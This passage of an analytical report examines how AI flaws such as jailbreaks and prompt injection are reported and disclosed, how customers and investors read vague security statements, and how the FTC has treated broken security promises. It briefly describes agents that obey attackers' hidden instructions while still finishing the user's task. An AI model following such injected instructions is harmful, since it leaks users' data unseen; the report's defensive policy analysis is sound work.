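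In the meantime, Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask companies to narrow their non-disclosure agreements and publish their criteria for judging severity. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has made some progress on severity by publishing a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

The proposed clearing house could be reluctant to embarrass the participating companies, because they would pay for the rewards. It would also depend on their cooperation, which fear of lawsuits may discourage. CERT/CC could publish a flaw after 45 days even if the vendor objected. A clearing house for jailbreaks might be unable to publish a method for extracting weapons instructions, in which case it would lose much of its leverage.

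Participants in a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI made a broader proposal. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, they called for standardised flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better infrastructure for sharing what researchers find. Shayne Longpre and his co-authors developed these ideas in a 2025 paper on third-party flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as anything that lets a system violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Under this definition, someone can report a jailbreak without first settling whether it is a vulnerability.

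FLARE-AI is a working version of the proposal. Longpre and his colleagues built it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A person reporting a flaw first says whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system stops the report, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal, and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Other reports have up to 30 fields, of which six are compulsory. The software then produces a standard report that the reporter can download or send to several companies, agencies and databases at once.

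The researchers found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the same flaw probably affects several models. FLARE-AI lets people who report a flaw send their report to several developers themselves. They can also send it to CERT/CC, whose staff say they can issue CVE numbers for AI flaws and notify every affected vendor. The CVE numbers could matter for companies such as OpenAI, which generally doesn't assign them to flaws on its own servers.

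When Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released their flaw-reporting system in July 2026, they described it as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). The system makes reports easier to send and read, but it doesn't oblige recipients to answer and has no deadline like Project Zero's. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

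### What AI companies ask of other vendors

AI companies now find many flaws in other people's software, so they have also had to write rules for reporting them. These rules show what the companies consider reasonable when another vendor has to fix the flaw.

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves disclosure timelines "open-ended by default" because the company expects its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, that take longer to resolve. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) allows it to publish without consent in some circumstances, including when there is credible evidence of attacks or when the vendor doesn't respond or "has not acted with appropriate diligence".

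Researchers who report flaws to OpenAI face the same open-ended timetable, but OpenAI gives them no matching list of circumstances in which they may publish on their own. OpenAI also states that its outbound policy creates no contract and that nobody may rely on it, so a vendor could not easily make OpenAI wait before publishing.

Anthropic uses a 90-day deadline for publishing flaws it reports before 1 January 2027. For flaws it reports from that date, it aims to publish after 30 days if they are critical or high in severity and after 45 days otherwise, or sooner if a patch comes out. According to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If a vendor hasn't replied after 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator and will publish on schedule.

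Anthropic promises to act promptly on vulnerabilities in its own products "to the extent feasible", but sets no deadline. Its policy asks researchers who report these flaws to wait for written permission before publishing them. If the new rules Anthropic follows when it reports flaws in other people's software also applied to its own products, a researcher could publish a serious flaw after 30 days without that permission.

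Anthropic has some good reasons for treating the two situations differently. Most of the flaws it reports are in open-source code, where anyone with a capable model could find them too, so delay is dangerous. Most are also ordinary coding mistakes with known fixes, whereas a better defence against prompt injection may take months of research. Anthropic gives maintainers a good deal of help, including drafting patches and agreeing on a pace when it has many flaws to report.

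But these reasons don't explain why Anthropic sets itself no deadline for ordinary mistakes in its own products, such as an error in a login system. A company that has paid engineers and can often repair a service for every customer at once should find a 30-day deadline easier to meet than a volunteer maintainer would. Google's Project Zero, by contrast, gives Chrome and Android the same 90 days as everyone else's products.

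Maintainers are already struggling to keep up. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, and to its knowledge maintainers had patched 629 of them, about 12 per cent. Many of the reports are recent, and the 3,225 that Anthropic sent without outside review may include false alarms, so the unpatched reports can't all be counted as failures. Still, the low share suggests that a 30-day target will often pass without a patch.

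Anthropic has not always met its own timetable either. Nearly three weeks after the company opened its public dashboard, the security firm VulnCheck counted ten findings that Anthropic still hadn't disclosed after the 90-day deadline. Anthropic has since published details of many more findings. VulnCheck also thought the policy contradicted itself about when details would appear. In the new version, Anthropic still aims to share details as soon as a patch is out but generally waits another 30 days before publishing "full technical details", and it doesn't explain how the two kinds of details differ.

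For each finding on the dashboard, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can check that they match what it recorded earlier. The company could do the same with reports of flaws in Claude. Customers could then see how many reports were open and for how long, without learning anything that could help an attacker, and Anthropic could not later change its account of what it had known.

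## How customers and investors read security statements

Hardly any customers will rerun an attack or check a hash, so how they interpret a company's words and whether those words change what they do both matter. Researchers have mostly studied these questions with advertisements, data breach letters and AI agents' permission requests. Applying their results to a company's reply about a flaw in its chatbot takes some guesswork.

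### Whether people believe vague claims

American courts usually excuse puffery on the grounds that reasonable people ignore it. Advertising researchers have tested that assumption since the 1970s, and *Puffery on the Market* (Osovsky, 2017) reviews their experiments.

In a 1980 study, Herbert Rotfeld and Kim Rotzoll showed people five commercials containing puffery and asked what the commercials had stated or implied, and whether it was true. On average, 80.5 per cent of participants picked up the literal claims and 44.7 per cent picked up claims that the puffery only implied. These figures measure how many people thought the commercials conveyed the claims, not how many believed them. In a later study, though, the same researchers found that people were as likely to believe puffery as factual claims.

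People also seem to forget how carefully a company chose its words. In *An Experimental Test of the Relationship of Advertising Language*, Harris, McCoy and colleagues had students read a story containing advertising slogans. Some read that a product called Eradicold "cures the flu", and others that it "fights the flu". Students often remembered the weaker kind of slogan as making the stronger claim. Similarly, if an AI company writes that it is "working to prevent" prompt injection, some of its customers may remember it as saying that it prevents prompt injection.

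Trying a product does not always correct a false belief about it. Jerry Olson and Philip Dover showed people advertisements claiming that a coffee had "no bitterness", then served them coffee brewed to be bitter. Those who had seen the advertisements were more likely to say it wasn't bitter. But in an experiment by Bruce Vanden Bergh and Leonard Reid, people who tried a pen after reading exaggerated praise of it thought less of the advertisement and were less inclined to buy. Exaggeration can therefore backfire when customers can judge the product for themselves. They may be unable to judge an AI assistant's security by using it, because an assistant that leaks data may look exactly like one that doesn't.

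### Whether vague claims change what people buy

Whether customers believe a slogan does not necessarily show whether it affects what they buy, so Timmons, McElvaney and Lunn (2019) tested choices in *An experiment for regulatory policy on broadband speed advertising*. They asked 367 Irish broadband customers, broadly representative of the country's adults, to choose among four invented providers, two with slow connections and two with fast ones. Within each pair, the advertisements stated identical speeds, but one provider charged more and used an empty technical-sounding label such as "TurboFast", while the cheaper one used ordinary praise such as "Great Value".

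Twenty-one per cent of participants chose a provider with a technical-sounding label and paid more for the same speed. Some may have been careless. This part of the experiment had no version without labels, so it can't show how many people would have chosen the more expensive provider anyway.

A second task did include such a version. Participants chose among four packages from one provider, and the fastest and most expensive package carried a technical-sounding label, ordinary praise or neither. Ordinary praise moved people towards faster packages. The technical-sounding label had no clear effect overall, apparently because it attracted people who had wanted a fast connection in the first task and put off those who had wanted a slow one. The researchers had not predicted this split, so the finding needs to be replicated.

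Buyers know little about broadband or AI security. In a study by Timmons and colleagues, four in five participants didn't know the maximum speed of their own broadband connection. The researchers suggest that people with little technical knowledge may reasonably assume that an impressive term is informative. Such people could read "enterprise-grade security" the same way.

Studies of real purchases are useful because people are spending their own money. The University of Missouri's *Why 'charming' matters* (2026) describes Michael Thomas's analysis of more than 219,000 Airbnb listings. He compared bookings for the same property before and after the host changed its description. Words such as "cozy" and "lovely" raised bookings by about 0.2 per cent, roughly as much as adding a factual claim. Thomas found no sign in the reviews that guests regretted their choice. But guests find out within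 a day whether a flat is charming, whereas customers who overestimated a chatbot's security might never find out, so researchers could learn very little from their satisfaction.

Puffery doesn't always help the seller. Among online businesses for sale, listings with puffery sold about 12 per cent faster but for 66 per cent less, according to Washington State University's *Exaggerated claims help online businesses sell faster but for less* (2025). Buyers may have distrusted the language. Owners who had weak businesses or were in a hurry may also have been more likely to exaggerate.

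Vague praise could work even on buyers who dismiss it. *Puffery as Occlusion* (Bao, Dukes and Xiao, 2026) models puffery as pure noise that takes up a buyer's attention. In the model, puffery helps the seller only if the buyer has limited attention and already leans towards the product, because it then discourages her from learning facts that would change her mind. This result is theoretical, but it suggests a harm that experiments testing whether buyers believe puffery would miss. For example, an office manager who already likes an assistant might read two paragraphs about its maker's commitment to security and stop before the sentence about what a security flaw exposed.

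Precise claims can also discourage people from looking further. *Skincare claims that look scientific changed shopping choices in an online experiment* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a working paper by Rui A and Elisabeth Honka of UCLA. Shoppers who saw numerical "clinical results" examined fewer products and were more likely to choose one that carried such a claim. A low attack success rate published without the number of tries behind it could likewise lead an AI company's customers to stop asking questions too early.

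### What people take from breach notices

A letter telling customers about a data breach resembles a reply about a reported flaw more than an advertisement does. In *You 'Might' Be Affected*, Zou, Danino and colleagues (2019) analysed 161 such notices, picked at random from the Maryland attorney general's database for the first half of 2018.

Seventy per cent of the notices used hedges such as "may" or "likely" that left it unclear whether the reader was affected. Forty per cent said there was no evidence that anyone had misused the data. Only 14 per cent stated plainly what had happened and which data were compromised. Zou and colleagues think both the hedges and the claims of no evidence play down the risk. Hedging is sometimes honest, though, because a company may not know whose files an intruder opened.

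The notices were also hard to use. Half required at least a tenth-grade reading level, and the median notice was 1,575 words long and recommended eight protective steps. A credit freeze, which stops criminals from opening new accounts in the victim's name, is among the most effective steps, but 73 per cent of the notices mentioned it only in an appendix.

Maryland required companies to say which types of data a breach involved, and 94 per cent did. It did not require the date of the breach, and only 64 per cent gave a specific date or range. This suggests that legal requirements shape what companies disclose, although 93 per cent gave the cause, which the law didn't require either.

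Counting words in letters can't show how recipients understood them, but earlier interviews by Zou and other researchers offer a little evidence. After the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, some customers complained that the phrase "may have been impacted" left them unsure whether they were affected. So a hedge that a lawyer adds for accuracy may confuse readers instead of reassuring them.

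What people say about breaches is also a poor guide to what they do. Zou and colleagues collect several examples:

- In a 2014 US survey, fear of identity theft rose after a breach, but 32 per cent of respondents said they ignored the notice and did nothing.
- Ten days after the Equifax breach, which exposed the records of almost half of the US population, fewer than 1 per cent had frozen their credit.
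- After a breach at the retailer Target in 2013, customers thought debit cards were less secure but used them about as much as before.

In a more encouraging 2016 survey, 62 per cent of respondents said they had accepted free credit monitoring. Accepting a free service is easier than most alternatives, and respondents may have exaggerated how responsibly they behaved.

The gap has several possible causes. In the Equifax interviews, people underestimated their own risk, didn't know what they could do or put off acting until something went wrong. If users of an AI product behave similarly, many will keep using it after a serious flaw even if they no longer trust its maker. Steady user numbers would then be weak evidence that a company's reply had convinced anyone.

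The same researchers' review of work on privacy policies and security symbols also suggests that people don't understand such material well. Readers find privacy policies hard to follow, and what they expect a company to do with their data often differs from what it does. Many people also ignore the symbol in a browser's address bar that shows an encrypted connection. A company therefore can't safely assume that customers have understood a limit on its promises just because a policy states it.

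### What users of AI products understand

Research on AI products has grown quickly since 2025, but most of it concerns how people use chatbots and agents and what they let agents do. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), people who had never used an AI agent tried several on simple tasks. They worked out what the agents could do mainly from the results, because the products gave few clear signs in advance. Professionals may be similar. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that practitioners often understood agents through what they could see. How closely they supervised an agent depended on the apparent risk, their trust in the agent, and how tired or busy they were.

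Both findings are worrying for prompt injection. An agent that has followed an attacker's hidden instruction may still finish the user's task correctly, so a user who judges it by results will see only a success. Months of good results could then convince the user that the agent is safe, and could influence that judgment more than any security statement, reassuring or alarming. Neither study tested this directly.

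People can also rely on a system they doubt, a mismatch between trust and behaviour that runs opposite to the one in the breach surveys. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, gave 15 participants a chatbot for security tasks and secretly made some of its advice wrong. Participants' trust depended on how familiar the task was and how confident they were in their own judgment. The title suggests that at least one person followed advice while suspecting it was wrong. A sample of 15 is large enough to show that this happens but too small to estimate how often.

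Some experiments on AI agent permissions probably make people more careful than they are at home. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), participants answered questions about their privacy concerns before deciding what an agent could access, and read a warning that the agent might collect incorrect or unnecessary data. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) asked participants to treat an agent's 18 simulated actions like those of a new assistant they were supervising. These methods are useful for comparing ways of asking for permission, but less useful for learning what customers expect after reading a launch post.

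None of these studies tested what people conclude from a company's reply to a disclosed flaw. The evidence from advertising and breach notices supports a guess, not yet tested on users, that many readers would take "we have fixed the issue" to cover more than one attack and "no evidence of misuse" to mean that nobody misused anything.

### Whether a warning corrects the marketing

OpenAI's warning about prompt injection in Atlas could plausibly correct any false impression left by the company's goal of an agent that people can trust. The experiments suggest that this depends heavily on when people see the warning and what instructions it contains.

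After participants had completed two tasks, Timmons and colleagues gave some of them a page explaining which descriptions of broadband speed are meaningful, and gave the others a history of broadband. Everyone had to spend at least 30 seconds on the page before choosing again. The share choosing the more expensive provider did not fall measurably in either group. However, the researchers report that people who had fallen for a label the first time became less likely to do so again, and that the explanation improved participants' understanding of the terms. Advice may therefore help some of the people who need it without changing the overall results much.

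These conditions were favourable because participants had to keep the page open and chose immediately afterwards. Many users had presumably already installed the Atlas browser by the time OpenAI gave its first long warning about it.

A warning inside the product is better timed than a public statement because people see it while they are using the product. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a browser extension that warns people about risks while they talk to a chatbot. Participants answered questions after a week without the warnings and again after a week with them. The researchers had predicted that the warnings would lower trust or make it more accurate. The warnings made people examine individual answers more carefully, but their ratings of overall trust in chatbots did not change correspondingly. Two of the five people whose trust rating rose also said they had become more cautious.

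This before-and-after comparison can't prove that the warnings caused every change, and the researchers note that their questions about correctness covered different periods. The result still shows that a trust score can miss a change in behaviour. Behaviour probably matters more for security, because a user who keeps Atlas out of her bank account is safer than one who logs in with it, regardless of how much either trusts it.

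This favours warnings that name an action to take, like the one Anthropic added to its coding tool's documentation, because developers can follow them whatever they think of the company. Researchers could test the Atlas case fairly cheaply by showing one group the launch post alone and another group the post with the warning, then asking both which accounts they would let the agent open.

### What investors do

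Investors have more reason than most customers to read carefully, and courts often assume they do. Stefan Padfield asked people about statements that judges had dismissed as puffery, and between 33 and 84 per cent of the investors considered them important. But only 45 respondents counted as reasonable investors, and people may call a statement important just because a researcher asked about it.

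Osovsky avoided the second problem by watching how people divided money. He recruited 465 people who invested outside their workplace pension and gave each an imaginary $10,000 to spread across four companies, which he had based on real court cases. One group saw puffery from all four companies and another saw none. The remaining two groups each saw puffery from two companies and neutral text from the other two, so he could compare the same company with and without it:

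| Company | What the puffery said | Average investment with puffery | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games maker | An acquisition would strengthen its development teams | $2,205 | $2,538 |
| Waste-to-oil firm | Famous investors were interested, and Bill Clinton had agreed to affiliate himself with it | $2,974 | $2,240 |
| Mortgage lender | It had strong internal controls and high ethics | $1,556 | $1,407 |
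| Medical-device maker | It was well positioned and had excellent leaders | $3,666 | $3,413 |

Only the difference for the waste-to-oil firm was statistically significant. Osovsky concludes that courts are usually right, but that puffery can influence investors when it sounds like fact. The claims about Clinton and the famous investors sound like fact, though a court called them puffery.

His experiment is weaker evidence that the other statements had no effect. The mortgage lender's claim about its internal controls is the closest to a security statement, and it was associated with an extra $149 of investment. Judging by the published margins of error, the true effect could have been anything from about $230 less to about $530 more, and $530 is more than a third of the original investment. Osovsky also suggests that sophisticated investors are less easily swayed. But those who called themselves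 sophisticated still put about $600 more into the waste-to-oil firm when they saw the puffery, compared with about $800 more for the others, and the groups were small.

Share prices show what investors do with real money. Economists use event studies to separate a company's news from movements in the whole market. They first estimate how the share usually moves with the market, then subtract the expected return from the actual one:

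abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share follows the market. If a share with an α of zero and a β of one falls 0.5 per cent on a day when the market rises 1 per cent, its abnormal return is −1.5 per cent.

Economists who applied this method to software vendors found that share prices fell further when the vendor had no patch ready at disclosure, when the flaw was severe, and when it threatened confidentiality. It made no difference whether the vendor or an outsider had discovered the flaw.

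An available patch seems to reassure investors, which gives companies a financial reason to announce a flaw and its patch together. But the larger fall in share price when no patch is available doesn't show that investors believe patch claims. Attackers can exploit an unpatched flaw immediately, so the fall may reflect the real danger. Vendors with no patch ready may also have worse security in general, or may have been surprised by a researcher who published early.

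Routine security announcements can have a tiny effect on share prices. SC Magazine reported that a researcher named Bettini looked at Microsoft's shares on Patch Tuesday, the company's monthly release of security fixes. Between the market's opening and close, the shares fell by 0.11 per cent in 2006, 0.29 per cent in 2007 and 0.45 per cent in 2008. On the following days they rose by 0.27, 0.21 and 0.49 per cent, which roughly cancelled the falls. These figures are not adjusted for movements in the wider market.

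An event study of AI flaws would also be hard to interpret. A single flaw in Copilot affects a very small part of Microsoft's business, and investors often learn of it only after the fix. If the share price doesn't move, investors may have believed the company's statement, or they may not have thought the flaw important enough to read the statement at all.

### The courts' assumption about readers

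When judges dismiss an assurance as puffery, as one did with some of the software company SolarWinds' general statements about security, they usually say that no reasonable person would rely on it. Experiments with consumers make that doubtful as a general rule, because people remember vague claims, often believe them and sometimes pay more because of them. The evidence about investors is more mixed and gives the courts some support.

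In *On Puffery* (2019), Rebecca Tushnet of Harvard Law School argues that judges should stop basing the puffery doctrine on "unsupported, mostly unsupportable" claims about how consumers think. She would keep it for statements whose truth is too hard to evaluate in court, which judges are qualified to decide. "We take security seriously" might well escape liability under her test too, since a court can't easily measure seriousness, but the judge would no longer have to say that customers ignore the sentence.

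The courts' caution has some merit. If every expression of concern could lead to a lawsuit, companies might say less about their flaws, and customers would lose useful statements as well as empty ones. The 0.2 per cent effect on Airbnb bookings, though real, is also a weak basis for liability.

Regulators have left more room for evidence about how people actually read such statements. In a 1984 policy that Timmons and colleagues quote, the Federal Trade Commission said it would generally not pursue obvious exaggerations that ordinary consumers "do not take seriously". A survey could find out whether ordinary consumers take a particular security statement seriously.

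## What the Federal Trade Commission has treated as a broken security promise

When the meaning of a security statement in an advertisement is fairly clear, the FTC can decide without a survey what ordinary customers would take from it. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone or that any particular customer believed the claim. It must still apply a legal test, and the result depends on the statement's exact words and on what the company was doing at the time.

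### How the deception test works

The Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The agency set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. An AI company might respond to a newly published flaw by telling reporters, "The issue has been fixed and no customers were affected."

The FTC would first identify the representation, meaning what the company told people directly or by implication. Leaving out a fact can also count if it makes the rest misleading. Here the company directly claims to have repaired something. It may also imply that customers can use the feature as they did before.

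Next, the FTC would ask whether the statement, taken as a whole, is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the company was addressing a particular group, such as security engineers, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the statement. If a claim has two reasonable readings and one is false, the company is responsible for the false one. This is a problem for patch claims, because "fixed" can mean that one attack no longer works or that the product now resists that kind of attack. A company can avoid most of the problem by saying which attack it means.

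Finally, the statement must be material, meaning it is likely to affect what a customer does, such as whether she keeps her email connected to the assistant. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, so the company would have to argue that customers didn't care whether the flaw was fixed.

A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If it announced that no customers were affected without searching its records, the FTC could call that deceptive even if nobody could find a customer who had been harmed. "We found no evidence of misuse" is safer, but it still implies that the company looked properly.

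### Unfairness, which needs no statement

A company can commit an unfair practice without saying anything about security. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh that injury. DFRLab's *"Reasonable" Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases*, a study from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, points out that consumers usually can't avoid the harm from bad security because most cannot audit a company.

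A company's statements can still affect the outcome. A risk warning may give the company a defence if the warning tells users how to avoid the harm. OpenAI, for example, advised Atlas users to stay logged out of sites where possible. The defence would be weaker if following the advice made the product nearly useless.

A balance statement resembles the last part of the unfairness test, but the FTC would want evidence that the product's benefits justify the remaining risk. In several security cases, it has pointed to cheap, readily available protections that the company had not used, which makes it hard to argue that a useful product required the risk. An AI company could truthfully reply that nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, but it would have more trouble explaining why it had left open an obvious way for data to leak.

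### Nomad's "security-first" bridge

In December 2025 the FTC announced a case against Illusory Systems, a Utah company that does business as Nomad. Nomad ran a bridge between blockchains, the shared ledgers that record digital currencies. When a customer deposited assets on one blockchain, the bridge locked them there and issued an equivalent on another, so it held a large pool of customers' assets.

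According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc*, Nomad changed its code in June 2022 in response to a security audit but did not adequately test the new version. The change stopped the bridge from checking requests properly, so people could withdraw assets that weren't theirs. Attackers began doing so on 1 August, others quickly copied them, and within hours they had emptied the bridge of about $186 million. Some "white hat" hackers had taken assets only to protect them and gave them back, and Nomad recovered about $37.5 million, but users still lost more than $100 million.

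The complaint quotes Nomad's website, blog posts, documentation and social media. Nomad called itself "security-first" and wrote that "Security is paramount". It also wrote, "We strive to take advantage of every tool that protects users." In one post it quoted its chief executive as saying, "We're secure... period".

Most of these phrases would be hard to prove false individually, but the FTC read them together as a claim that Nomad "implemented secure software development practices". The agency then had to prove that Nomad hadn't followed such practices. A company's records can show whether its engineers tested their code, whereas a theft alone doesn't show that the company was careless.

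The FTC alleged that Nomad's tests mostly checked that the bridge accepted valid requests, and not whether it would also accept certain invalid ones that Nomad could have foreseen. It also alleged that Nomad had no clear process for handling vulnerability reports, no written security plan, too few security staff, no automatic alarm for suspicious transactions and no switch to stop the bridge. Without an alarm, Nomad first heard of the attack from a social media user, and its lead engineers debated whether screenshots of it were fake. Without a switch, an engineer on a plane had to send pieces of code by chat, and the company shut the bridge down only after it was empty.

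Internal messages made Nomad's position worse. Months before the theft, an engineer had told the chief executive that the rush to release code was preventing proper testing. On another occasion, a fault in Nomad's website cost a user money, and executives refused to reimburse him because, the chief operating officer said, "there are no guarantees of safety". In an investigation of an AI company, the FTC could similarly compare a launch post with the results of pre-launch tests.

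The agency also had some evidence that the security claims were material. Customers stood to lose substantial sums, and an outside analysis had found that Nomad held more assets per user than a competitor did. The analysis took this as a sign of "deep trust in Nomad's security". Similar evidence might be harder to find for a chatbot, which people choose for many other reasons.

The complaint contains one count of unfairness, for Nomad's poor development practices, and one of deception, for claiming to have good ones. The proposed settlement would prohibit Nomad from misrepresenting its security and require it to run a full security programme, have an independent assessor examine the programme every two years, and return any recovered money it still held. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, says Nomad would also have to be able to quickly pause any system that takes irreversible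 actions if the system behaves unexpectedly. That requirement would apply easily to an AI agent that can make payments.

Nomad settled, so no judge decided whether the FTC had read the phrases correctly. The company could have argued that "security-first" and "we strive" are puffery, and that none of the listed phrases mentions testing. The agency could have replied that "We're secure... period" is about as definite as a security claim can be, and that Nomad had stressed the importance of thorough testing elsewhere in its marketing. The case is good evidence that the FTC will read vague phrases together, though it does little to show that a court would agree.

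The FTC would find OpenAI's statements about Atlas harder to challenge than Nomad's. OpenAI set a similarly ambitious goal of trust, but it also warned plainly that prompt injection was unsolved, and the FTC would have to consider both. An AI company that published only the goal would be in a position closer to Nomad's.

### Illuminate Education's promises to schools

Illuminate Education sells software to schools. Between December 2021 and January 2022, hackers used the login details of an employee who had left more than three years earlier to access the personal data of about 10 million students. According to Inside Privacy, the FTC alleged that Illuminate had stored students' information without encryption and had not removed inactive accounts. An outside vendor had warned the company of many weaknesses as early as 2020.

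The FTC approved a final order against Illuminate on 5 June 2026. The order prohibits the company from misrepresenting its security or how quickly it will tell schools and students about a breach, according to National Law Review's *When "We Take Security Seriously" Isn't Enough* (2026). Illuminate must also delete data it doesn't need and publish a schedule for deleting the rest.

The FTC's allegations against Illuminate concern promises more definite than a general assurance that it took security seriously. One was a promise to notify schools promptly after a breach, which the FTC could compare with the date the schools heard. The article's title might suggest that the FTC penalised a company for saying it took security seriously, but that phrase is the commentator's summary of such assurances, and he does not attribute it to Illuminate.

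AI companies make a few security promises specific enough for the FTC to check. Anthropic, for example, promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, and the FTC could check the company's emails to see whether it does. But that promise is made to researchers, so the agency would have to show that it mattered to consumers. It would have a much easier case against a company that broke a promise to tell users about a leak within a fixed time.

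### Claims about updates and encryption

The closest precedents for a misleading patch claim involve ordinary software. In December 2015 the FTC announced a settlement with Oracle over Java SE, which hundreds of millions of people had on their computers. Oracle had told users that installing its updates would keep their systems safe and secure. But an update removed only the most recent earlier version of Java. Any older versions stayed on the computer, where attackers could still exploit them.

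The FTC considered Oracle's security statement deceptive because it didn't mention that updating Java could leave old versions installed. Even if the new version was secure, the statement would still mislead users, because they cared about the safety of the whole computer. The omission also affected what they did, since anyone who knew about the old versions could have deleted them. The settlement required Oracle to tell users during an update if old versions remained and to offer to remove them.

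Perplexity's claim that it had fixed the vulnerability in Comet raises a similar question, because a user who knew how much was still unfixed might have kept Comet away from her email. But Oracle's internal documents showed that it knew its update process was inadequate, while Perplexity may have believed its fix was complete. The remaining risk is also harder to identify in a model, because nobody can list all the attacks that still work on it, while an old copy of Java is easy to find on a computer.

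The ASUS case, which the FTC settled in 2016, involved a statement displayed by software. Owners of the company's home routers could press a button to check for new firmware, the software built into the device. The tool often reported that their firmware was current when ASUS had already released a newer version with important security fixes, so owners who relied on the message had no reason to look further. According to DFRLab, ASUS's security failures helped expose information including dates of birth and tax returns.

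An AI company makes the same kind of claim when it tells customers that they do not need to do anything. The claim is usually true of a hosted product such as Copilot, but it could be false for a coding tool that customers install themselves.

Zoom's case was simpler because the claim had a technical meaning. Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption for its video meetings, which means that only the participants hold the keys needed to see and hear them. But Zoom itself held keys, so it could have accessed the meetings. The FTC only needed to decide whether the product worked as advertised, not how much security was reasonable. An AI company would face the same problem if it wrote that its agent never sends data to outside websites and a researcher showed that it did.

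### Forty-seven cases from 2002 to 2024

To measure how often the FTC objects to particular practices, DFRLab's researchers searched the agency's online library for consumer-protection cases tagged "privacy and security" and found 306. They kept the 47 that involved a vulnerability or an outsider breaking into a computer system and rested only on the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. This excluded thefts of paper files, crimes by insiders, and cases under more specific laws, such as the one on children's privacy.

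The researchers then read the complaints and sorted the alleged failures into types, using keyword searches to check their work. They left three cases out of this step, including Zoom's, because each concerned one specific false claim. All 44 remaining complaints used the word "reasonable" about security.

Five of the 44 complaints faulted a company for having no process to receive and deal with outsiders' reports of vulnerabilities. The companies were the phone maker HTC, the cinema-ticket seller Fandango, the camera maker TRENDnet, ASUS and the online shop CafePress. In at least three of these complaints, the FTC wrote that the missing process delayed the company's opportunity to correct vulnerabilities. It used nearly the same words about Nomad, so it has faulted at least six companies for this.

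This is a small share of the cases, but it bears directly on AI vendors. Piao and colleagues found 96 AI vendors without a reporting channel, and the FTC has repeatedly called such a channel part of reasonable security. A missing channel alone would probably not support a case. In the complaints described here, the agency listed it alongside other failures, and an unfairness case also requires actual or likely injury.

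When the FTC argues that a company should have known better, it usually cites warnings from security experts, earlier attacks on other companies, its own previous cases, or the availability of a cheap remedy. Experts have warned about prompt injection for years, so an AI company could hardly claim it didn't know about the risk. The FTC could point to a cheap remedy only for particular protections, such as asking the user before an agent sends an email.

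The survey's main weakness is that it covers only the cases the FTC chose to bring, so it can't show how many companies behaved similarly without attracting attention, or which investigations the agency dropped. Some of its counts also call for caution. It reports 17 complaints about well-known vulnerabilities but names only 14 companies in support, although it does name a company for each of the five complaints about the lack of a reporting process.

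In the first case in the survey, from 2002, Microsoft settled charges that it had misrepresented its security and privacy practices. The resulting order became the model for many later ones. Such orders normally last 20 years, although those for Nomad and Illuminate last ten.

### What a settlement can and cannot do

When a company settles with the FTC, no judge rules on whether it broke the law, and the settlement binds only that company. Other companies' lawyers read these settlements closely because they show what the FTC may object to next, but a court can disagree with the FTC.

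LabMD, a medical testing company, was one of the few companies to fight an FTC complaint about data security. In 2005 an employee installed file-sharing software that exposed a file with information about 9,300 patients. A security firm called Tiversa found the file and offered to fix the problem for a fee. When LabMD refused, Tiversa went to the FTC, which brought a complaint in 2013. An FTC administrative judge dismissed the complaint because there was no evidence that anyone except Tiversa had opened the file. The commissioners overruled him in 2016, holding that the exposure itself was an injury.

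In 2018 a federal appeals court cancelled the FTC's order against LabMD. The court objected that the order "does not instruct LabMD to stop committing a specific act or practice" and instead demanded a complete overhaul to meet an undefined standard of reasonableness. It did not decide whether the exposure of private information is enough for an unfairness case. The question still matters for AI flaws because researchers often show that an attacker could have read someone's data but do not identify anyone whose data was actually read.

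The FTC responded by writing more specific orders. Of the 14 later orders in DFRLab's survey, 12 require regular penetration testing, in which experts try to break into the company's systems, and six require a second proof of identity at login. An order telling an AI company to make its model reasonably resistant to prompt injection might be too vague to enforce, as the LabMD order was. An order would be easier to enforce if it required the company to test each release against a set of attacks, or barred it from calling a flaw fixed before retesting it.

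The FTC also has difficulty recovering money for defrauded consumers. For about 40 years, it mostly used Section 13(b) to do this, but in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the provision did not allow it. In *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to a Senate committee in April, the agency accepted that the ruling was correct and repeated that Congress could pass a law to restore the power.

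Without a settlement, the FTC now has to win a final order in its own administrative process and then bring a second case in federal court, according to *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper. A company that expects to face only a general deception claim can therefore resist paying for a long time, though it may still agree to pay to end the case.

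Breaking a final order is more expensive. The FTC's release on Nomad gives a maximum penalty of $51,744 per violation, and each day a company keeps disobeying can count as a separate violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken an earlier privacy order. So a first misleading security statement may cost a company little directly, but the resulting order makes the next one much riskier.

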